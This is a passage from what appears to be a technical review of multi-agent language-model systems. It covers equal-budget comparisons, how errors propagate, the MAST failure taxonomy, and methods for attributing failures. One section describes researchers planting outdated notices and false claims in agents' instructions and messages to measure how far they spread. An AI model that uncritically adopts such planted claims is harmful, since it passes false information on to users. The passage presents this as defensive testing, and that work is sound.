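The independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and the single agent 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630/0.534 = 1.18. For the orchestrated groups, which succeeded 46.3% of the time, the ratio is 1.01. The well-known figures measure trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues define in words as the extra work that results from coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the execution traces. An orchestrated group can therefore have an amplification of 4.4 and produce hardly any more wrong answers than a single agent.

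Trace-level amplification also did not help predict scores once the equation included the other measurements (p = 0.66). Kim and colleagues think amplification is lower in orchestrated groups because the orchestrator checks the workers' results before combining them. A third measure, the number of factual errors, is consistent with this. Groups with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent on average, and independent agents made 4.6% more. Nobody compared or voted on the independent agents' outputs, so their amplification figure of 17.2 does not measure the effect of majority voting.

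### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. A single model received the whole allowance, while five kinds of group had to divide it among their members. In the sequential group, a planner splits the question into steps, a worker handles each step and passes its result on, and an aggregator writes the answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both sets of questions:

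| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential group | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The groups beat the single model only at 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason properly. The single model's lead over debate was largest at 1,000 tokens, where splitting the budget left each debater with too few, and nearly vanished by 5,000, when each debater had enough.

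The systems had equal token limits but used different amounts. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically wrote fewer than 300 visible thinking tokens when working alone and about 500 in the sequential group. The single model did better with fewer tokens, which strengthens the main result. The imbalance also weakens the clearest exception. On the harder questions, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the single model by three to five points at every limit from 500 tokens up, but the single model may not have been using all the tokens it was allowed. At a limit of 5,000, asking it to consider different readings of the question before answering raised its score from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for debate.

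A group of models that scores lower than a single model on average can still solve questions that the single model can't. Tran and Kiela tested both systems with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 of the harder questions. Both were right on 265, only the single model on 124, and only the sequential group on 72. Choosing the better system for every question would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single model alone. The group explored about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped it find answers that the single model missed, but it also strayed from the question more easily. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the group's reasoning contained the right answer but its final reply didn't.

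### Equal calls

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) measured the budget in model calls. Its multi-agent system had a planner that sets subgoals, an executor that acts, and a critic that comments when the executor gets stuck. All three were the same 7-billion-parameter model, and an automatic procedure improved their prompts through trial and error. The single agent was an executor alone, and each system could use the same number of calls to improve its prompts.

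On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, an agent with no optimized prompt succeeded 65.7% of the time, the optimized single agent 75.4%, and the optimized team 76.9%. The team solved nine tasks that the optimized single agent failed, but failed seven that the single agent solved. Chance could easily produce this two-task difference (p = 0.80).

The paper's full title includes the phrase "equal inference cost", but the team and the single agent made equal numbers of calls only during optimization. In the final test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0, so under PACE's rule even a larger lead would not have counted in the team's favor. When Dylan and colleagues gave the team as many optimization attempts as the single agent, and therefore more calls, the two tied at 73.9%. On a simulated shopping site, the team did worse, with an average score of 0.185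 against 0.245, but this difference too could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Dylan and colleagues conclude that all the value comes from the executor, because the procedure left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. But the system also reached 75.4%, with 24% more calls than the single agent, when they optimized only the critic's prompt and left the executor's at its default. This result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. A critic may be able to replace a better executor prompt, even if it adds little on top of one. They tested only one small model on 134 tasks, so they could easily have missed a true difference of a few points in either direction.

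### Where groups have a better case

The tasks in these last two experiments give groups little to divide because their steps must be done in order. One task is to answer a question that chains several facts together, and in another a robot has to open a fridge before it can take out an egg. Ke and colleagues built a benchmark, MASBench, that varies five properties of a task separately: the longest chain of dependent steps, the number of intermediate results to carry forward, the number of results that one step must combine, the number of independent parts, and the number of planted falsehoods. They rate long chains as needing the least coordination and planted falsehoods as needing the most. Overall, they find that the benefit of a group depends on this structure, on how the test checks the answers, and on how capable the orchestrator and workers are.

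The clearest advantage of a collective system is that it can finish sooner when a task splits into independent parts. If five searches take six minutes each and combining the results takes two, five workers finish in eight minutes and a single agent needs 32, even if they use the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues' finance tasks can be split this way, and groups were also far more accurate on them, though probably with larger budgets. Orchestrated groups gained almost nothing on BrowseComp-Plus, where the searches are hard to separate because one page often determines what to look for next.

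Groups may also help when a single model cannot make good use of everything it has to read. Tran and Kiela came closest to testing this on an equal budget, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. They damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B and compared the single model with the sequential group. The single model was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the group was clearly better at 70%. The group also did better when they masked 70% of the tokens. The single model stayed ahead when they deleted tokens or added sentences that were on topic but irrelevant. The group therefore seems to cope better with corrupted text, but not with text that is merely longer.

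When documents exceed a model's context, a vote is not a fair baseline, because none of the voters could read everything. A single agent that reads the documents in portions and keeps notes is a better one. PACE would count it as a single model as long as the only output it reads is its own. It would take longer than a group of readers, but its notes might preserve links between documents.

Anthropic's research system, described in 2025, has several agents search at once, and this kind of task suits groups best. Anthropic reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, a figure Kim and colleagues also cite. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic attributes much of the advantage of groups to the extra computation. With that many more tokens, a better report could come from dividing the work or simply from searching more. To separate these effects, a tester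 would have to let a single agent search until it had used the same number of tokens. Neither Anthropic's results nor Sakana AI's results for Fugu include this baseline.

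## How does an error in one component reach the final output?

Dividing a task into steps creates more chances for error. If a system gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, all five are right in 0.95⁵ = 77% of runs. With twenty steps, all are right in 36% of runs. If a checker examines every step before the next one begins and corrects 80% of the errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the five-step system gets every step right in 0.99⁵ = 95% of runs.

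This calculation assumes that any uncorrected error ruins the output, that errors in different steps are independent, and that the checker never spoils a correct step. In practice, errors often cluster in hard tasks. Clustering makes a vote less reliable, but it raises the success rate of a chain. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs, the system would succeed 95% of the time without any checker. If false alarms lead the checker to turn 2% of correct steps into wrong ones, success falls from 95% to 86%. At 4.2%, the checker introduces as many errors as it fixes.

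### A checker with the same blind spots

The 80% figure also assumes that the checker doesn't share the solver's blind spots. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for a checker that does. Let p be the probability that a step is wrong, q the probability that the checker would miss an error at that step, and ρ the correlation between the two. The probability that an error occurs and gets past the checker is

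P(wrong and missed) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With p = 0.05, q = 0.2 and no correlation, the probability that a step contains an error the checker misses is 0.01, as in the first calculation. With ρ = 0.2, it is 0.027, so the checker misses more than half of the solver's errors and the five-step system succeeds only 87% of the time. At ρ = 0.46, a seemingly moderate correlation, the checker misses all of them and the success rate falls to 77%, the same as without a checker. Testing the checker on errors planted at random steps would not reveal this problem.

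Banu compares this with a software experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A calculator or a set of program tests is less likely to miss the errors that a language model misses than another language model is.

### How an error passes from one component to the next

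An error spreads most simply when one component makes a false statement and another builds on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, meaning that the output's conclusion would no longer hold if the claim were removed or reversed. Suppose one agent wrongly reports that a project needs version 2 of a software library. The next agent may write code that works only with version 2 but never mention the version. A search of the trace for the false statement would miss the error in that code.

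Weak claims can also look stronger as they pass from one model to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier stages had found substantial evidence.

Errors also arise when one component leaves out information that another needs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a run in which one agent had information about what kind of username a login required but didn't pass it to its supervisor, which then failed to log in. Summarizing a request can cause the same kind of error. If a user asks for a hotel under €150 with breakfast included, and the orchestrator gives a worker only "under €150", the worker can follow its instructions correctly and still return a hotel without breakfast.

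In the remaining route, a developer changes one component and another starts to receive inputs that it can't handle, even though no message contains a mistake. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed this up as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives an example from a company's document search. This kind of search uses an embedding model to turn each document and the user's question into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model, but questions still went through the old one. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers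 from them for nine days before a user complained.

An improvement to one component can cause the same kind of trouble as a careless change. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe therefore judges changes to its assistant for marketing software by their effect on the whole system. Before a launch, Adobe replays a set of real user questions that no development team has worked with. Software compares the old and new runs, and human reviewers focus on the questions where an internal decision or the answer has changed.

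### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues wanted to know which failures actually occur in groups of models. They collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies with roles such as programmer and tester. Human experts first studied 150 traces and worked out 14 failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST:

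| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
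| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

MAST's often-cited Cohen's kappa of 0.88 measures agreement between human annotators on only 15 traces. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with humans was lower, at 0.77.

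The percentages are shares of all the failures that o1 found, and one run can contain several failures. They don't show which failures made the final output wrong. For example, step repetition is the most common failure, but it may only waste model calls.

Withholding information is rare in MAST, which is surprising because the agents in HiddenBench mostly failed to mention their private facts. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agents in each MAST system share an orchestrator and a workspace, which may explain the difference by leaving them less to withhold. Withholding may also be undercounted, because a missing message is harder to notice in a trace than a repeated step.

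Cemri and colleagues found that many frameworks had checkers, but that their checks were superficial. For example, ChatDev might check that a chess program compiled but not whether it followed the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall objective, ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points.

All the traces come from models of the GPT-4, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama generation, so the frequencies are a poor guide to systems built in 2026. The categories remain more useful, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to newer models to compare failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification showed the largest gap, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the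 definition, since a system that checks a wrong answer and then delivers it has verified incorrectly. Even so, weak checking persisted in better models.

Some of MAST's failure categories depend on how the system works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports that three modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) have no counterpart when each agent keeps its own separate context. The frequencies also vary between models. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that each underlying model had its own pattern of failures. MAST's percentages are therefore a poor basis for planning a new system's checks.

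### Planting an error

A trace can show that an error was present, but not what would have happened without it. Fault injection answers this by experiment:

1. Run the system on a set of tasks without changing anything, and keep the traces.
2. Choose a component and insert a known error into its output or instructions.
3. Run the same tasks again.
4. At each later step, record whether the component repeats the error, depends on it, rejects it or never uses it.
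5. Compare the final outputs with those of the unchanged runs.

In the leap-year system, a tester could force Solver A to give the wrong answer "18 days" in a hundred runs. If the user still reads "18 days" in thirty of them, the rest of the system stopped the error 70% of the time. Runs in which Solver A is left alone show how often "18 days" would have appeared anyway.

Xie and colleagues tested how an error spreads between agents in six popular frameworks. They put an outdated notice about moving a data source into the first agent's instructions, then measured the share of agents that relied on it as the run went on. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even when some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

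This result is less alarming than it sounds, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions and a reviewer can't reject a notice without some evidence that it is out of date. An accurate notice should spread just as far. How far an error spreads depends heavily on how it enters the system. In a different test, Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim into an ordinary message. The claim reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs for nearly every combination of framework and task type, though official-sounding versions spread far more widely.

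The researchers describe the spread with a model like those for epidemics. Let sⱼ be the probability that agent j currently relies on the false claim, and β the chance that reading a message from such an agent makes the reader rely on it too. An agent that doesn't yet rely on the claim starts to do so in the next round with probability

1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ),

where the product covers every agent whose messages it reads. For groups in which all the agents read each other, the estimate of β was 0.37. An agent that reads one affected colleague therefore has a 37% chance of adopting the claim, and one that reads three has a chance of 1 − 0.63³ = 75%. Repetition makes the claim more persuasive even if all three colleagues copied it from the same place. The estimated chance that an agent dropped the claim again in any round was only 2.5%.

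This measures the spread of one particular error, whereas the amplification figures from Kim and colleagues mostly measure extra work.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks with a manager and several workers, an error planted in the manager reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the other workers saw it only if the manager passed it on. This is a good reason to check the manager's instructions carefully. But a worker's mistake can still make the final answer wrong, for example if the user asked for a figure that only that worker looked up.

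Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct the longer they remain. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the agents had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error. But later interventions will nearly always come after more affected work, so these numbers don't show that later corrections were less likely to succeed.

By simple arithmetic, a single checker that repaired 80% of faulty outputs at the end of the five-step chain would raise success from 77% to 95.5%, slightly more than five checkers along the way would. Checking early still has practical advantages, because an error may be easier to see before later work hides it, and there is less to redo.

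The proposed remedy checks messages along the way by splitting each one into individual claims and comparing them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back for correction and, depending on its settings, looks for outside evidence about claims it can't settle. This kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### Disturbing a pipeline of neural networks

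A tester can plant a false sentence in a system of language models but not in a chain of image-processing networks. There, the tester can instead disturb the input and see which components change their outputs. Chowdhury and D’Souza (2026), in *SETA*, did this with a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects such as signals and signs in a camera image. For certain objects, it calls one of five classifiers, for example to read the limit on a speed sign.

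SETA first runs the system on the original image and records what every component produced. It then adds fog, snow, blur or some other disturbance to the image and runs the system again. The results should stay nearly the same. The detector may lose objects but must not find new ones. The boxes around the remaining objects must overlap their old positions by more than 90%, and their labels must not change. A classifier must also return the same label as before. No one has to supply the correct answers, because SETA only compares the two runs.

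If any component breaks its rule, SETA counts the run as a failure. It then calculates how often each component broke its rule in failed runs and divides by the total for all components:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σⱼ FCⱼ, where FCᵢ = failed runs in which component i deviated / all failed runs.

If the detector deviated in 80 out of 100 failed runs and a classifier in 40, their scores would be 0.67 and 0.33. The experiment called only two of the five classifiers. These are some of the published scores:

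| Component | Impulse noise | Snow | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each column should add up to 1 under the formula, but the snow column adds up to 0.38 and the brightness column to 1.05, so the scores can't be shares of the blame. At most, they suggest that the detector is the component most often involved.

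SETA's scores may also attribute the detector's mistakes to a classifier. Suppose fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, so the system never calls the speed-sign classifier. SETA adds to the classifier's count because the classifier ran on the clear image but not on the foggy one. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations, which could approximate causes only if the rules for every component were thorough enough. The method also can't find a mistake that stays the same when the image changes, such as a detector missing a signal in both clear weather and fog.

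### A catalogue of 150 incidents

Experiments with planted errors leave open which errors occur in real use. Paul and Nandy, who described the document-search failure, tried to find out by collecting 150 incidents. Of these, 97 came from public reports and issue trackers for 12 open-source projects, and 53 were anonymized reports from companies. They included only incidents with a documented cause that had affected users or alerted an engineer on call. Two researchers sorted them into 23 failure modes in five categories:

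| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An outdated document index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented statements after a poor search |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holding up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless repeated attempts |
| Integration | 24 | Components expecting different data formats |

These counts don't show how common each failure is in general. The company reports came from a few organizations, and the public ones mostly concern two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Problems that users report to an open-source project may also differ from those that companies handle privately.

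In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing all its health checks. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to discover these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true share is probably higher, because the catalogue could not include failures that nobody noticed. *MAESTRO* also reports that faulty runs often finished without any clear error signal. At Adobe, the most serious category of error is a wrong answer that looks right to the user.

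Paul and Nandy also tested remedies, but only on one system, which they built from six components: a router, a document search, a component that reorders the search results, a language model, a tool runner and an orchestrator. They designed one artificial fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy. One remedy, a circuit breaker, cuts off a component that fails repeatedly and gives the others a fallback response. With it, a fault reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. Quality checks between components caught 73% of the silent failures. One of these checks required an average document similarity of at least 0.62, so it would have caught the faulty index, whose average was 0.41.

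Systems with at least three remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the comparison is weak because many companies already retry failed operations automatically. They also chose both the faults and the remedies, which probably made the remedies look more effective than they would be against unanticipated faults.

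## Which component caused a given failure?

A user asks the small question-answering system what year a bridge opened. The router sends the question to Solver A, which has no reliable information about the bridge and invents a year. The checker accepts the draft, and the user gets the wrong year. Failure attribution should tell the developer which component and step to repair. Even though this trace has only three steps, the two main definitions of responsibility lead to different answers.

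### The earliest decisive error and the point of no return

One definition comes with Who&When, a benchmark from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that component i made at step t, keep everything before it, replace the mistake with a correct action, and continue the run. The mistake is a decisive error if this turns failure into success:

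Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause. The bridge run would have succeeded if Solver A had given the correct date, or if the checker had rejected the wrong date and Solver B had then looked up the right one. Solver A acted before the checker, so its mistake counts as the cause. The router acted even earlier, but the definition covers only mistakes, and sending a short factual question to the cheap solver was arguably reasonable.

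TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, describe, looks for the point of no return, the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation of steps 1 to t fails.

The run could still have succeeded after the solver invented the date, because the checker was designed to catch such errors. Failure became inevitable when the checker accepted the draft, so the checker is responsible.

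Both answers can be useful, because improving the solver would reduce the number of invented dates and improving the checker would catch more of them. But a method that names the solver would be right by one definition and wrong by the other, so scores on the two benchmarks measure slightly different skills.

Both definitions are less exact than their formulas. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after a correction "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that no later component makes a mistake, so correcting the first mistake would always save the run, even if the original run had already recovered from it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the run continue after the correction.

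The point of no return has the opposite problem, because on a strict reading failure would become inevitable only at the very end. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a later component nearly always has a small chance of noticing the error and starting again. Chen and colleagues therefore consider what each component is supposed to do, and treat an error as recoverable as long as a component responsible for catching it has yet to act. If the checker's instructions had covered only spelling and format, the solver would be responsible after all.

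### How people labelled the failures

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of models for each of 126 tasks, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a fixed team with an orchestrator, and have up to 130 steps. Most tasks are questions that require searching the web or reading files.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. They read the logs and checked the websites the systems had visited, but did not rerun the tasks with corrections. The labels therefore depend on their judgment of what a correction would have changed.

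The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent, a coding system, has only one agent, so Chen and colleagues treat its planning, orchestration and tool-use modules as the components. The benchmark also includes working copies of the systems.

The main difference is that Who&When's traces record only what each component produced, while TraceElephant's also record what each one received. In the earlier hotel example, nobody could tell from the outputs alone whether the worker ignored the breakfast requirement or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for at least 21% of Who&When's failures, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the logs.

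The three annotators of TraceElephant agreed fairly well before discussing their labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions, so the step labels fall slightly short. The paper also describes dividing the traces evenly among the annotators, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled at this stage. The annotators later reached unanimous decisions, but agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

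### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to do this work:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names a component and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

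The table shows their original results with GPT-4o. Each figure is the average of four tests, on short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% that the paper's abstract attributes to "the best method" come from two different methods. The method that was best at finding the component was worse than chance at finding the step.

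Reading step by step is vulnerable to false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 0.95²⁹, or about 23%, chance of reaching a decisive error at step 30. Binary search also compounds mistakes. A trace of 64 steps requires six decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time. On the longest traces in Who&When, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the decisive step.

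Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods on the long runs. GPT-4o first read the whole trace to choose a component, then checked that component's steps one by one. It found the right component in 57.0% of runs and the right step in 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for reading everything at once. A developer may not need the exact step. When the researchers accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, reading everything at once was correct in 43.1% of the long runs and reading step by step in 33.6%.

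On TraceElephant, the best method that worked from the trace alone let GPT-4o look up the input and output of any step. When it also had the correct answer to the task, it found the right component in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%, averaged over the three systems. These figures fell to about 54% and 17% when Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, so the full records helped most with finding the step. A developer would normally have these records, but often wouldn't have the correct answer outside testing. Without the correct answer, accuracy with the full trace was 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step.

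Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One, where the method located 8% of errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan may look sensible until its consequences appear. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports an analysis of 10,000 runs by single agents, which found that a poorly specified plan was worse than no plan.

### Replaying the run

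A developer with a working copy of the system can test a suspected step more directly by correcting it and running the rest again. Chen and colleagues added such replays to their best method. A model first proposed up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. The software then reran the task, changed the instructions at the suspect step so that the component would avoid the mistake, and let the system continue.

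Replay raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%, or by about six failures out of 220. Accuracy in identifying the component barely changed, at 66.7%. The replays lasted only three steps after the correction, so they tested whether the system's behaviour improved locally but couldn't show whether the correction would have made the run succeed.

Chen and colleagues kept the replays short because randomness in later steps would obscure the result, and because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not lead to success. Such failures may have no decisive error.

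One successful replay also proves little, because the system behaves randomly and might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Suppose a run succeeds in six of ten replays after a developer corrects step 12, and in four of ten when the system repeats step 12 without a correction. The estimated effect of the correction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.22. The developer would need roughly 50 replays of each kind to distinguish an effect of this size from chance. If the system searches the web, the developer would also have to save the pages, because they might change between replays.

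Chen and colleagues describe a method called FAMAS that uses the randomness between runs. It repeats the failed task in full many times and analyses the collected traces statistically.

### Graphs of the steps

An alternative to running the system again is to work out which steps depended on which. EMFA, the method of Liao and colleagues, uses a language model to do this in five stages:

1. Find the step at which the failure became visible, usually the final answer.
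2. Divide the trace into subtasks and connect each step to the earlier steps whose information it used.
3. Trace these connections back from the failure, then go forward again and mark where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. Separately, look for loops in which components repeat work without making progress.
4. Choose at most two suspects from the connections and two from the loops.
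5. Judge which suspect's correction would have saved the run.

The last stage is a thought experiment by the model. Liao and colleagues point out that this resembles how the human experts labelled Who&When.

The search for loops mattered most on the short runs, where EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of cases with it and 33.3% without it. EMFA also has built-in rules for borderline cases, such as whether to blame the planner or the component that carried out the plan. On the short runs, it found the right step 50.0% of the time with GPT-4o but only about 40% with three newer open-weight models. This may mean its instructions suit GPT-4o particularly well.

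*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for connecting two steps. Step p must come before step q and be both necessary and sufficient for it. These conditions exclude coincidences, but they can also exclude real causes. If an aggregator adds two workers' figures together, neither figure is sufficient to produce the total. If two workers supply the same wrong figure, and either one alone would have led to the same result, neither is necessary.

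DCFA then estimates the effect of a correction by joining corrected versions of the early steps to the original later steps and having a model predict the outcome. Since the later steps were responses to the uncorrected early steps, the combined trace may describe a run that could never have happened. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report an improvement of up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods in finding the step that caused the failure.

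### Training a model for the task

Another approach is to train a model on labelled failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network that works with a text encoder. The network processes the steps before and after a given step separately, because the earlier ones help show whether the step was reasonable and the later ones show its consequences. It also summarizes everything each component did, then gives every component and every step a probability of being at fault.

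After training on 3,208 runs, ASCon identified the component that caused the failure in 81.0% of 790 new runs and the step where it occurred in 63.3%. All these runs came from the same six systems and belong to the TracerTraj collection, whose makers produced labels by replaying runs and planting faults. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon's accuracy fell to 45.7% for components and 20.1% for steps. Much of what it had learned was probably specific to those six systems or to that way of producing labels.

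ASCon could still help a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3% of Who&When's failures by itself and in 43.5% when Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's probabilities to its prompt.

Results for trained models are also hard to reproduce. AgenTracer, an earlier trained model, reportedly found the right component in about 64% of Who&When's failures, but it scored 50.0% when Jiang and colleagues tested it. Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild AgenTracer and three other methods that had no runnable public code. They could not match the published results and left all four out of their comparison.

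### The best results of 2026

The strongest results on Who&When come from the EMFA paper and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The latter includes scores for recent commercial models that simply read the traces. In the table, CHIEF is an earlier method that uses a causal graph, and its scores come from Liao and colleagues' comparison.

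| Method | Component, short runs | Component, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once (2025) | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 72.4% | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |

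EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the long runs is two failures out of 58. The commercial models did about as well as EMFA without any special procedure, so much of the progress since 2025 may come from better models. But the published percentages for these models correspond to 63 short and 28 long runs, about half the benchmark. On the long runs, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by one failure in finding the step. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

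Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at this task. This is true among the small open-weight models they tested, but the commercial models did much better than those. With the same kind of prompt, the small models found the right step in 0% to 11% of the long runs and the commercial models in 25% to 39%.

### What the models detect but don't report

Zheng and colleagues mainly asked whether models fail at attribution because they don't detect the error or because they detect it but don't report it. They studied seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a trace, it produces a long list of internal numbers at the end of each step. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from these numbers whether a step was the decisive error, then selected the step with the highest score.

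They also tried an intervention they call grafting. A transformer has many attention heads, which determine what earlier text it draws on. Zheng and colleagues looked for heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, and for others that strongly influenced the model's answer. During a new run, the first group votes for a step, and the intervention strengthens that step's number in the output of the second group. Averaged over the seven models, the right step was found this often:

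| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| The best of three prompts for each model | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| Grafting | 31.1% | 21.4% |
| Probe | 42.6% | 24.0% |

The models therefore seem to contain more information about the error than their answers show. In this kind of model, the numbers at the end of a step depend only on the text up to that point, so the probe can't have used the later consequences of the error.

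But the comparison between probes and prompts is uneven, because the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model did not. For example, decisive errors in Magentic-One cluster in the early steps, and a probe could learn that pattern without recognizing any mistakes. A second probe given only each step's position and component would show how much of the first probe's accuracy comes from such patterns. Zheng and colleagues also tested probes at two places in every layer of each model. If they used the test runs to pick the best place, the reported scores are too high. Grafting is better evidence that the models can use the information. However, it also needs labelled runs to identify the heads, and it sometimes made the models worse at naming the component.

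### When there is no single culprit

Suppose the small system had two checkers and both missed Solver A's invented date. Who is responsible then depends on how the system combines their decisions:

| Rule for rejecting a draft | Earliest decisive error | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
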